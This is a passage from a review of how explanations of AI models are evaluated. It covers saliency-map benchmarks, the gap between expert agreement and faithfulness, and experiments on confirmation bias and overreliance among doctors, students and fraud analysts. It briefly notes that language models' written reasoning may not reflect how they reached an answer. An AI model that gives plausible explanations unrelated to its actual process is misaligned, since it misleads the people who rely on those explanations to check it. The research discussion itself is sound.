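The gap has persisted in later work. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses 520 findings from the same benchmark. GradCAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses the outlines to test whether language models that accept images can locate disease. A model that passes can find the disease when asked, but it may have based its diagnosis on something else.

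### How much of the overlap comes from position alone

Hearts are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map can overlap with an enlarged heart without responding to anything in the particular image. To check for this, Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the area each map marked, then created controls by shifting the box, placing it at random or centring it in the image. Qiu compared the map with whichever control did best for that finding.

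A fixed box succeeded every time for enlarged hearts. GradCAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, beat the controls on only two to four of seven findings in one collection and two of eight in another. Three radiologists beat the controls on four to seven findings, so the test can be passed.

The size of the marked area also affects IoU. With one common network, the boxes from class activation mapping were typically 5.9 times as large as the radiologists' boxes. A box of that size cannot have an IoU above 1/5.9, or 0.17, even if it is perfectly centred. Qiu found that technical choices, such as the brightness threshold for drawing the box, could change a result by more than most reported differences between methods.

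### Units that experts can read

Many explanations come in units that no expert uses. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) point out that single pixels and words are usually too small to mean much by themselves. Surgeons discuss safety in terms of organs and other structures, so they can do little with a separate number for every pixel. The benchmark, whose name stands for "Features Interpretable to eXperts", tests whether software can group pixels, words or measurements into units that experts would recognise.

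The benchmark covers six tasks. The two medical tasks are finding safe areas to cut in images of gallbladder surgery and recognising disease in chest X-rays. The two text tasks concern politeness in four languages and emotion in Reddit comments. One astronomy task uses maps of matter in the universe, and the other uses measurements of objects whose brightness changes.

Its measure, FIXScore, is an average of averages:

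$$\text{FIXScore}=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_d}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of small features in the input, such as pixels, and $m_i$ is the average score of the proposed groups that include feature $i$. A feature in no group scores zero. For the two medical tasks, a group's score is its highest IoU with any of the marked structures. For the other four, experts helped design a scoring rule. In the maps of matter, for instance, a group scores well if it consists only of dense clusters or only of empty regions.

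Suppose an image has ten pixels, four showing the heart and six showing a lung. The software finds the heart exactly and groups three of the lung pixels, leaving out the other three. The heart pixels score 1, the grouped lung pixels score 3/6 = 0.5 and the others score 0, so the FIXScore is (4 + 1.5 + 0)/10 = 0.55. But if the software puts the whole image into one group, every pixel scores 6/10, so this useless grouping gets a higher FIXScore of 0.60.

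This also happened on the surgery images:

| Way of grouping the pixels | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Square patches | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Super-pixels (Quickshift) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Segment Anything, a large model that outlines objects | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| CRAFT, which maps concepts found in a network | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Random groups | 0.11 | 0.04 |

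Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. The low scores support this, but the score for the undivided image shows that a higher FIXScore does not always mean more readable units. The chest X-ray marks also came from a pre-trained model that outlines anatomy, because the team could not find a dataset with both disease labels and anatomical outlines.

On both text tasks, single words scored highest, although the benchmark's premise is that words are too small. For politeness, this follows from the formula. A group's score is the average similarity of its words to the one category, such as gratitude or apology, that suits the group best. A single word is scored by its similarity to the category that suits it best, so dividing a text into larger, non-overlapping groups cannot raise the score.

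### Written explanations and expert criteria

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison with expert judgement to explanations written by language models, which are easier to read than lists of pixels but may cite evidence that no expert would use. It used seven tasks, replacing the chest X-rays with predictions of cardiac arrest and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

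For each task, OpenAI's o3 model first searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria. One criterion for sepsis is that an age over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed, added and revised criteria. They left about 90% of the draft unchanged, perhaps because it was good, though a list that people edit often ends up closer to the draft than one they would have written from scratch.

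Another language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring:

1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges repetitions.
2. It rejects claims that have no basis in the case or do not explain the answer.
3. For each criterion, it collects the related claims and judges whether together they match it completely (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).
4. Each claim receives its best score on any criterion, and rejected or unrelated claims receive 0. The final score is the average over all claims.

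An explanation with two claims that fully match, one that partly matches and two that are irrelevant scores 2.5/5 = 0.5.

These are the ranges for six models, including GPT-5.2-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four of the tasks when the prompt simply asked for an answer and an explanation:

| Task | Agreement with expert criteria | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a comment | 0.87 to 0.92 | 27% to 41% |
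| Type of astronomical object | 0.63 to 0.89 | 4% to 24% |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.32 to 0.68 | 39% to 68% |
| Sepsis risk | 0.36 to 0.56 | 59% to 65% |

Accuracy cannot be compared between tasks, because the medical questions had two possible answers and the others had many. But the first two rows show that an explanation can cite the kind of evidence experts want and still support a wrong answer. On cardiac arrest, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest agreement, at 0.68, but was right only 45% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 68% of the time with an agreement of 0.53. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent correlation between agreement and accuracy, and asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably raise agreement.

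The automatic scorer has been checked only to a limited extent. Six of the paper's authors, all doctoral students whom the experts had trained, reviewed 35 explanations and rated the alignment judgements 92% accurate, but their agreement on those judgements, corrected for chance, was only moderate (0.41). The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and mostly agreed with the scores, but they found errors. The sepsis expert objected that the scorer judged a high temperature and fast breathing separately when the diagnosis depends on the combination.

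The choice of scorer can also affect the ranking. On gallbladder surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro ranked last of the six models when GPT-5-mini scored them, but first when the open model Qwen2.5-VL did. The paper describes the rankings as largely consistent, which is true for the maps of matter but not for gallbladder surgery.

### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

Inferring that an explanation is faithful because it agrees with expert judgement usually relies on a weak assumption, that a model with good results uses the same evidence as experts. Suppose a model diagnoses patients well, experts do so by looking at the lesion, and the explanation highlights the lesion. Concluding that the model also looks at the lesion, and that the explanation is therefore faithful, requires this assumption.

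Suppose a network correctly detects a collapsed lung in 100 X-rays. In 70 it relies on the lung, and in 30 it relies on the chest tube that doctors have already inserted as treatment. Radiologists mark the lung in all 100. A perfectly faithful method marks the lung 70 times and the tube 30 times, so it agrees with them in 70% of cases. A method that always marks the lung agrees with them in 100%, but misdescribes the network in 30 cases. Choosing the method with the higher agreement would therefore hide the network's reliance on the tube.

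*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that works on separate patches of the image, and compares its maps with those from three post-hoc methods. In one patient whom the model wrongly diagnosed with a collapsed lung, all four maps highlighted the chest tube, which is a real shortcut for classifiers. The maps were useful because they marked something a radiologist would not accept as evidence of the disease.

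If the network had always relied on the lung, both methods in the example would have scored 100%. Expert agreement is therefore a fair test of faithfulness only when the tester already knows that the model uses the same evidence as experts. People usually want the explanation in order to find that out. Saporta and colleagues describe heat maps as a way to see whether a network is focusing on a clinically irrelevant part of the image. A map can show this only if it differs from the doctor's judgement when the network relies on such a part.

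Measured overlap with expert annotations can also rise while faithfulness falls. Qiu combined a classifier's map with one from a separate network trained without disease labels. In an exploratory comparison, the combined map overlapped better with radiologists' boxes under strict criteria than the standard maps did. But when Qiu covered parts of the image and measured how the classifier's output changed, the combined map was the least faithful of the three tested. This makes sense because the second network's map added information about unusual areas of the chest that the classifier may not have used. Qiu chose the design using the same boxes used to score it, so the gain in overlap is less certain.

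Agreement with experts is still some evidence of faithfulness if the explanation method could locate the lesion only through the classifier. If a map built only from the classifier's signals repeatedly highlights small lesions in unpredictable places, the classifier probably responds to them. The position controls and the scrambling test help rule out other sources of agreement, such as typical anatomy or edges in the image. The inference is much weaker for a language model, which can write a textbook account of sepsis regardless of what produced its answer.

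Havaldar and colleagues illustrate their score with two models that correctly predict sepsis. One model's explanation cites fever and a fast heart rate, and it scores higher than the other's, which cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress. But if both models had relied on the patient's age, the lower-scoring explanation would be the more faithful. The score would not reflect this, because the formula uses only the case, the answer, the explanation and the criteria. The paper treats faithfulness as a separate quality and does not claim to measure it. It also suggests training language models to produce explanations that match expert criteria, but such training could change what a model writes without changing how it decides.

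### What expert agreement can measure

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that a faithful explanation is useless if nobody can read it. Jin and colleagues are right that an attribution is only as interpretable as its features. A complete saliency map for one of the cosmology maps in FIX would contain 4,356 numbers, one for each pixel, and a cosmologist could learn little from checking them one by one.

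This is a good reason to let experts choose the units, but not to let them decide which units the explanation should highlight. The list of units has to include things that experts consider irrelevant. The chest X-ray task in FIX includes only 14 anatomical structures as units, so a group of pixels that exactly covered a hospital tag would score close to zero. A developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts would want "hospital tag" and "chest tube" on the list as well as "heart" and "left lung".

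Experts also disagree with each other, so perfect agreement with one of them isn't a sensible target. In the chest X-ray comparison, radiologists who already knew the diagnosis still placed about one point in nine outside their colleagues' outlines. The human benchmark allows for this by showing how well another expert would have scored. Havaldar and colleagues instead let users replace the criteria with their own, so the same explanation can get different scores from two hospitals.

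With these allowances, the scores can measure whether an explanation uses terms that experts understand and cites evidence they consider relevant. Finding out how agreement affects experts' trust requires separate experiments with readers.

Agreement might also be useful as a warning that a particular prediction is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the training hospital, a second US hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image. Between 47% and 66% of the models' positive findings were false alarms, so a working warning would have been valuable.

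At the training hospital, the convolutional network's map was more chest-centred for a correct finding than for a wrong one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In Hanoi the figure was 62%. The network's confidence was better at separating correct findings from wrong ones, at 65% in the training hospital and 69% in Hanoi. Adding the map to a confidence-based warning system tuned at the training hospital never improved this figure by more than about one percentage point, and it made the convolutional network's warnings worse in Hanoi. Once confidence was taken into account, findings with chest-centred maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital but more likely to be right in Hanoi.

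The measure was coarse, since a map can lie entirely on the chest and still miss the lesion. Comparing the map with the lesion itself might work better, but a radiologist would have to outline any lesion on every new X-ray, and the hospital would then already have the radiologist's diagnosis.

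## Experiments on confirmation bias

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that part. If the bright area on a chest X-ray covers the bottom of the left lung, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch in the lung, to the edge of the heart beside it, or to some trace of how the hospital's machine processes images. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued that clinicians supply the missing feature themselves. A doctor who would have looked for a cloudy patch assumes that the model found one and based its output on it.

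*Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* similarly warns that people tend to interpret explanations favourably even when the system is not accurate or trustworthy. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit such criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* and still see a need for explanations. Experiments can test the part of this dispute that concerns how people read explanations.

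### What an experiment has to vary

Confirmation bias is easy to mistake for a reasonable use of knowledge, since it can be sensible to trust a model more because it agrees with you. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that the hospital has bought a model that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. The doctor is 95% sure that a patient has pneumonia rather than a collapsed lung, and the doctor and the model make their mistakes independently. If the model also predicts pneumonia, the chance that it is the better model rises from 50% to 59%. If it predicts a collapsed lung, the chance falls to 25%.

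When a faithful explanation agrees with a doctor's view, the doctor can reasonably trust the model more, because the explanation lets the doctor check whether the model relies on something sensible. But if the explanation has no connection with the model, its agreement with the doctor's view is not evidence about the model and should not affect the doctor's trust. Overreliance differs from confirmation bias because it does not require a prior belief.

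To separate these, an experimenter has to know what readers believe before they see the explanation, and then vary three things independently:

- whether the explanation agrees with that belief;
- whether the explanation is faithful;
- whether the model's output is right.

Readers with confirmation bias would trust unfaithful explanations more when those explanations match their beliefs. The available experiments vary only one or two of the three relevant factors: the explanation's faithfulness, its agreement with the reader's belief, and the reader's domain knowledge.

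### Doctors and students judging invented explanations

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied agreement and faithfulness. They recruited 22 doctors and 22 computer science students for three tasks:

- Telling male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught the students how to do this but not the doctors, so the students were the experts.
- Telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar-looking species. The researchers taught both groups.
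- Telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught nobody, so the doctors were the experts.

Each task had four images. Participants classified an image themselves, saw an explanation of a model's prediction, and rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Han and colleagues told participants that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

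In reality there were no models. The researchers drew the highlighted areas by hand, either on the part of the image that an expert would look at or somewhere irrelevant. They also gave each explanation an invented "F-score" for faithfulness, which was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. A real F-score would be the share of altered copies of the image for which the explanation gives about the same output as the model. Each task had four images, one for each combination of a high or low score and a relevant or irrelevant highlighted area.

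The table shows how much the average rating changed when one feature of the explanation changed. An asterisk marks the differences that Han and colleagues report as statistically significant.

| Change in the explanation | Butterfly sex, untaught doctors | Butterfly sex, taught students | X-rays, students | X-rays, doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right area instead of wrong, high F-score | −0.1 | 1.5* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
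| Right area instead of wrong, low F-score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0 | 1.11* |
| High F-score instead of low, right area | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| High F-score instead of low, wrong area | 0.8* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The experts' trust depended on whether the explanation marked the right area. The same was true of both groups when they judged butterfly species, which they had all learned to identify. Students who had only just learned to tell male from female butterflies responded much as doctors did to X-rays, so the effect does not require years of professional training.

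The second row of the table is evidence of confirmation bias. With an F-score of 0.05, the explanation describes the model badly wherever it points, so the highlighted area should make almost no difference to doctors' ratings. Yet doctors rated a model 1.11 points higher when the unfaithful explanation marked the diseased area. The top row is not evidence of bias, because an expert is right to reject even a model that is 97% accurate when a faithful explanation marks the wrong part of the image.

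This fits the hypothesis of Ghassemi and colleagues but doesn't fully test it, because Han and colleagues measured recommendations and did not ask doctors what they thought each model had detected. The doctors may also have given the F-score little weight because it was new to them, which is a different mistake from favouring their own beliefs. One wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats". But the doctors didn't ignore the F-score entirely, since a low score lowered their recommendation of a model by 0.82 points when the explanation marked the right area.

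Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weaker. Laypeople tended to prefer high F-scores, though only one of the four differences was significant. On the X-rays, the students hardly responded to anything.

The statistics need some care:

- The sample was small, and Han and colleagues filtered it further. They kept experts only if they had classified all four images correctly, which probably made the contrast between the groups sharper. They say they kept laypeople only if they had classified all four incorrectly. Somebody guessing between two answers would do that only once in 16 attempts, but the students' average differences on the X-rays are consistent with all 22 having been kept. "Incorrect" may have included answers such as "don't know".
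- The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.0001 and says this equals 0.05/36, a correction for having run 36 tests. In fact 0.05/36 is about 0.0014, and the asterisks fit this larger number. Under the stated threshold, the doctors' difference of 1.11 would not count as significant, because its p-value (the chance of so large a difference if there were no real effect) is 0.000245.
- The appendix gives the doctors the same two test statistics for butterfly species and for X-rays, although the average differences are not the same. One pair may be a copying error.
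- When Han and colleagues compared doctors directly with students on the unfaithful X-ray explanation that marked the right area, the difference was not significant (p = 0.15).

The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that experts respond to explanations that look right, even when told that the explanations are unfaithful. It is much weaker evidence that experts are more prone to this than laypeople.

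### How readers respond when the model agrees with them

Confirmation bias can also affect how closely people look at evidence. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students and recorded a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which features had influenced it, shown through highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a text.

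Participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation to test whether people were reading. The AI had agreed with the participant's first answer in all of these trials, and 87% of people missed the instruction. If a person and a model make the same mistake, the person is therefore likely to pay little attention to an explanation that could have revealed it.

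People may skim explanations they agree with simply to save effort, and here this seems to have done little harm. Final accuracy was 75.1% for decisions made in under two seconds and 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on hard cases. The researchers also designed the study for a different purpose and did this analysis afterwards.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Text explanations were the most persuasive, especially for people with no experience of AI, who switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The main problem for these participants was overreliance, since text explanations led them to abandon correct answers almost as often as incorrect ones.

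In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) report confirmation bias in predictive policing, where software suggests places to patrol. They tested 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience. In each of eight rounds, a participant read fictional investigation notes and chose a crime hotspot, then saw the AI's choice and made a final decision. The AI's choice came with a text explanation, a picture, both, or no explanation.

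The form of explanation had no effect on how well lay participants' trust matched the AI's reliability, and the researchers saw no major differences among the officers. On a scale from −100 to 100, officers who saw text and picture together reported an average trust of 61, compared with 41 for the other officers, but only about three officers saw each form of explanation. Officers chose the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds on average, and lay participants in three. The researchers designed the task so that the AI was right in four rounds and the notes in five, so always following the notes would have beaten both averages.

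The evidence for confirmation bias comes from written comments. Half of the officers said they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation. Some participants in both groups appreciated or trusted the AI more when it agreed with them. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that participants often fell into confirmation bias, but they didn't vary whether the explanations agreed with participants' beliefs. The pneumonia example also shows that trusting an assistant more when it agrees can be reasonable. Other comments suggest overreliance. Twelve lay participants said they accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

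### Explanations that lead readers to the wrong reason

Legal knowledge does not necessarily protect readers from misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani, in *How do I fool you?* (2019), studied how explanations affected 47 law students' trust in a model for bail decisions. The "black box" was really an interpretable model, so the researchers could show its rules to some people and ask whether it deserved trust. Participants who judged the explanations did not see those rules. Misleading explanations persuaded law students to trust an untrustworthy model. The study surveyed students rather than judges, and it did not test whether they would follow the model in a real bail hearing.

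An explanation can also mislead without containing anything false. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It used no other information, such as grades or test scores. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model was still 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

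Each of the 83 participants judged eight candidates and could see the model's prediction for each one. One group saw the candidate's profile and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third also saw charts comparing the candidate with others, along with three similar candidates and their real exam results. "Trust junk" is the paper's name for such material, which makes a model look more trustworthy but does not help anyone assess it.

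Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also reported more trust in it than the group that saw least (25.3 against 16.8 on the study's scale). The group that saw least rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while both other groups rated it at 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of gender bias, overall bias or ethics. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people who saw least raised possible problems with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

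Nobody fully identified the features the model used, and only three people were partly right. One law student called the model unfair because test scores, grades and class rank can't capture a whole person, but the model had used none of them. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a similar step, in which a reader supplies a sensible reason and attributes it to the model. The explanations encouraged this by displaying every feature in the data, as if the model had used them all.

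The experiment does not establish confirmation bias, because the researchers did not record participants' prior beliefs about bar candidates. More information may have made participants trust the model regardless of those beliefs. It may also have distracted them from the pattern in the predictions, which was easier to notice when they had little else to look at.

### Persuasive arguments from language models

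To isolate overreliance, an experimenter can choose questions on which readers have little basis for an opinion. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. There were five groups of 25 people:

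| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Rated as helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| R1's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
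| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

The last column shows how often participants said that the material helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said this most often about the one-sided argument, although it could not describe R1's process because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it afterwards with instructions to explain why the answer was correct. They said it least often about R1's own reasoning, which may not be faithful, as the experiments with planted hints showed, but at least came from the model that gave the answer. Readers' sense of having understood a model is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness.

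Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false trust. Their results only partly support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and by that measure the group with no explanation did worst. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. Written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Both types of explanation therefore seem to have given readers some useful information.

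The stronger result is that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the two-sided one (p = 0.017), after allowing for differences between participants and between questions. The two-sided argument also led to more correct judgements than no explanation (60.4% against 53.1%, p = 0.032), but R1's written reasoning did just as well (60.5%). People accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided arguments than with no explanation, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.156).

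### Remedies tested and remedies proposed

Two-sided explanations are the most promising remedy in these experiments, but Palod and colleagues tested them as a remedy for overreliance, on people chosen because they could not solve the problems. Some participants still said they knew an answer immediately, and they are the ones most like a professional with a settled view. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, so the difference may be due to chance.

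There is a plausible reason for such a drop, however. In the paper's sample problem, R1's answer was correct, and the argument against it listed mistakes that somebody might make in solving the problem, none of which R1 had made. A model asked for objections will write some even when there is nothing to object to, and these could make a knowledgeable reader lose confidence in a correct belief. But objections would also have to lower the confidence of a reader whose belief is wrong in order to help them.

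Another remedy, supported by some evidence, is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion. Spillner and colleagues report that Buçinca and co-authors tested this and two similar designs in 2021. The designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, though participants liked them less. However, deciding first could increase confirmation bias, because it gives people an opinion to defend. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, participants who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it when the AI disagreed, possibly because they had become attached to it or because they had thought about it carefully.

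Han and colleagues propose educating users and developing simple measures of faithfulness that users can understand. Their own experiment partly tested both proposals. They explained to participants how to read a faithfulness score and showed the score next to every explanation, but the doctors still favoured unfaithful explanations that marked the right area. Longer training might work better, as might a blunter presentation, such as withholding any explanation that scores below some limit. Correll and colleagues think better data literacy would help but not be enough. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, warnings about shortcuts also had mixed results.

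*Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernandez-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking whether an attribution corresponds to the human concept that a reader sees in it. For the X-ray, a doctor who believes that the model detected a cloudy patch would have to state that belief and test it on other images, some with a patch and some without. This tests the reader's interpretation as well as the map, so it addresses the gap that Ghassemi and colleagues identified more directly than a general faithfulness score does. A doctor with a patient waiting would not have time to do this for every image, so developers would probably have to run such checks in advance.

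Mehrotra and colleagues recommend that organisations judge a system by the quality of the decisions people make with it, rather than by how much people trust it, and let users depart from its advice. They also suggest exploring software that helps people weigh evidence about their own hypotheses instead of giving them a recommendation to accept or reject. They did not test any of these proposals in their experiment.

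## Trials with professionals doing realistic tasks

A bank or hospital considering explanations usually already has a model's predictions, so it needs to know whether its staff would decide better with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone. Many studies instead compare people who have both with people who have neither, and so attribute any benefit of the prediction to the explanation.

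Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly without help, 86% with a model's predictions, and 87% with both predictions and saliency maps. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might credit the maps with a gain of 7 percentage points, although 6 of those points came from the predictions.

### Studies that cannot isolate the explanation

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2018 study by Lundberg and co-authors. Five anaesthesiologists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. They did better with predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone, but the study had no condition with predictions only.

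Studies that compare people working alone with people assisted by AI are likely to give a positive result whether or not the explanations help, because predictions usually help by themselves. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, includes 87 such studies, of which 76 reported positive results. The effects of explainability were mixed.

Other studies measure opinions instead of decisions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had rated as being at high risk of deterioration. Each participant saw attributions, counterfactuals and rules for every patient. All three raised participants' reported trust in the model and understanding of it. Attributions raised both the most, and Brown and colleagues advise developers to prioritise them. But no group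 worked without explanations, and the study did not measure whether anyone judged a patient more accurately. A clinician on the research team had confirmed that all five patients appeared to be at high risk, so the results do not show whether the same explanations would raise trust in a false alarm.

Some studies use only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) did so to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance. When the advice is always right, even an explanation with no useful content raises people's accuracy if it persuades them to follow the advice.

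### Fraud analysts reviewing real orders

Amarasinghe and colleagues avoided these problems in a trial at a large online retailer. The retailer's model gives each order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most orders below 500 and declines most orders above 617, and human analysts review those in between. In the trial, the three professional analysts available for this work reviewed real past orders, about 15% of which were fraudulent. They could approve each order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

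The trial had seven conditions, each with 500 orders. In the first, analysts saw only the details of the order. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In three more, they saw the details, the score and the six most important features according to LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees) or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for such models). The last two were placebos, one highlighting features chosen at random and the other highlighting irrelevant details such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

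The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{0.8\times\text{value of good orders declined}+3\times\text{value of frauds approved}}{4\times\text{value of all good orders}}$$

A good order counts for four times its price because the customer is expected to spend another three times that amount in future. Declining a good order costs 0.8 times its price, since half of these customers abandon the purchase and a tenth never return (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its price, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the further fraud that lax checks attract. An escalated order counts as correct but adds ten minutes to the decision time.

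Because the two kinds of error have different costs, an analyst can make more correct decisions and still lose more money. For example, if three of 20 $100 orders are fraudulent, an analyst who declines three good orders and approves one fraud is right 80% of the time and loses $540 out of a possible $6,800, or 7.9%. An analyst who declines no good orders but approves two frauds is right 90% of the time and loses $600, or 8.8%.

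The results were:

| Shown to the analysts | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
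| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant difference in losses, accuracy or the share of orders escalated between the score alone and any of the real explanations. LIME had the highest share of correct decisions and the highest losses, but because the difference in losses was not significant, they do not conclude that LIME costs the retailer money.

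Most of the differences the study treats as real concern speed. The score saved analysts about 28 seconds per order and cut the share of orders they escalated from 5.9% to 2.2%. It also raised the share of correct decisions by about 6 percentage points. TreeSHAP explanations then added about 16 seconds per order, and TreeInterpreter explanations about 14. Since the retailer pays for its analysts' time, these explanations made the outcome slightly worse.

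The analysts said they were sure of their decision more often with the real explanations than with the score alone, by over 10 percentage points. They were less confident with the placebos, so they could tell that something was wrong with the placebos, but their decisions were about as good. If surveyed, these analysts would have recommended the real explanations, although the trial found no benefit from them.

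The trial measured speed better than losses. Each condition included only about 75 frauds, and even the gap between 8.9% and 11.6% was not significant, so a moderate benefit or harm could have gone undetected. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, in which TreeSHAP was the first explanation and the placebos came last. By the end they may have learned to ignore unhelpful highlights, which would make the placebos seem less disruptive than they would be to a newcomer. Unlike at work, the analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the trial.

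### Why an earlier study of the same task found a benefit

In 2021, Jesus and co-authors tested the same three explanation methods on the same retailer's orders with the same three analysts, and concluded that explanations significantly increased accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to differences in design. The earlier study raised the share of frauds to 50%, counted every error equally regardless of the order's value, and did not let analysts escalate. It also used fewer orders (200 in each control condition and 300 in each explanation condition) and no placebos.

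The change of measure alone does not explain the difference, because explanations also did not significantly raise plain accuracy in the later trial. A simple change in the mix of orders does not explain it either. If half the orders had been fraudulent and the analysts' error rates had stayed the same, their accuracy would have been about 69% with the score alone and 64% to 65% with the real explanations.

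Analysts may behave differently when half the orders are fraudulent and they cannot escalate a doubtful one, or the earlier benefit may have been due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their trial which change mattered. Their result is still the better guide for the retailer, because its analysts face a low fraud rate and can escalate doubtful orders.

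### Heat maps for radiologists

The most favourable result with professionals comes from medicine. Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked radiologists whether lung lesions were visible in chest X-rays. To isolate the effect of a heat map, they randomly assigned each radiologist to see a model's score either alone or with the map. They ran a parallel experiment in which factory workers inspected electronic products for defects.

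Hatherley and colleagues report that the radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those with the score alone. They quote Senoner and colleagues' finding that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. If the maps had only made radiologists trust the model more, they would also have followed its wrong predictions more often.

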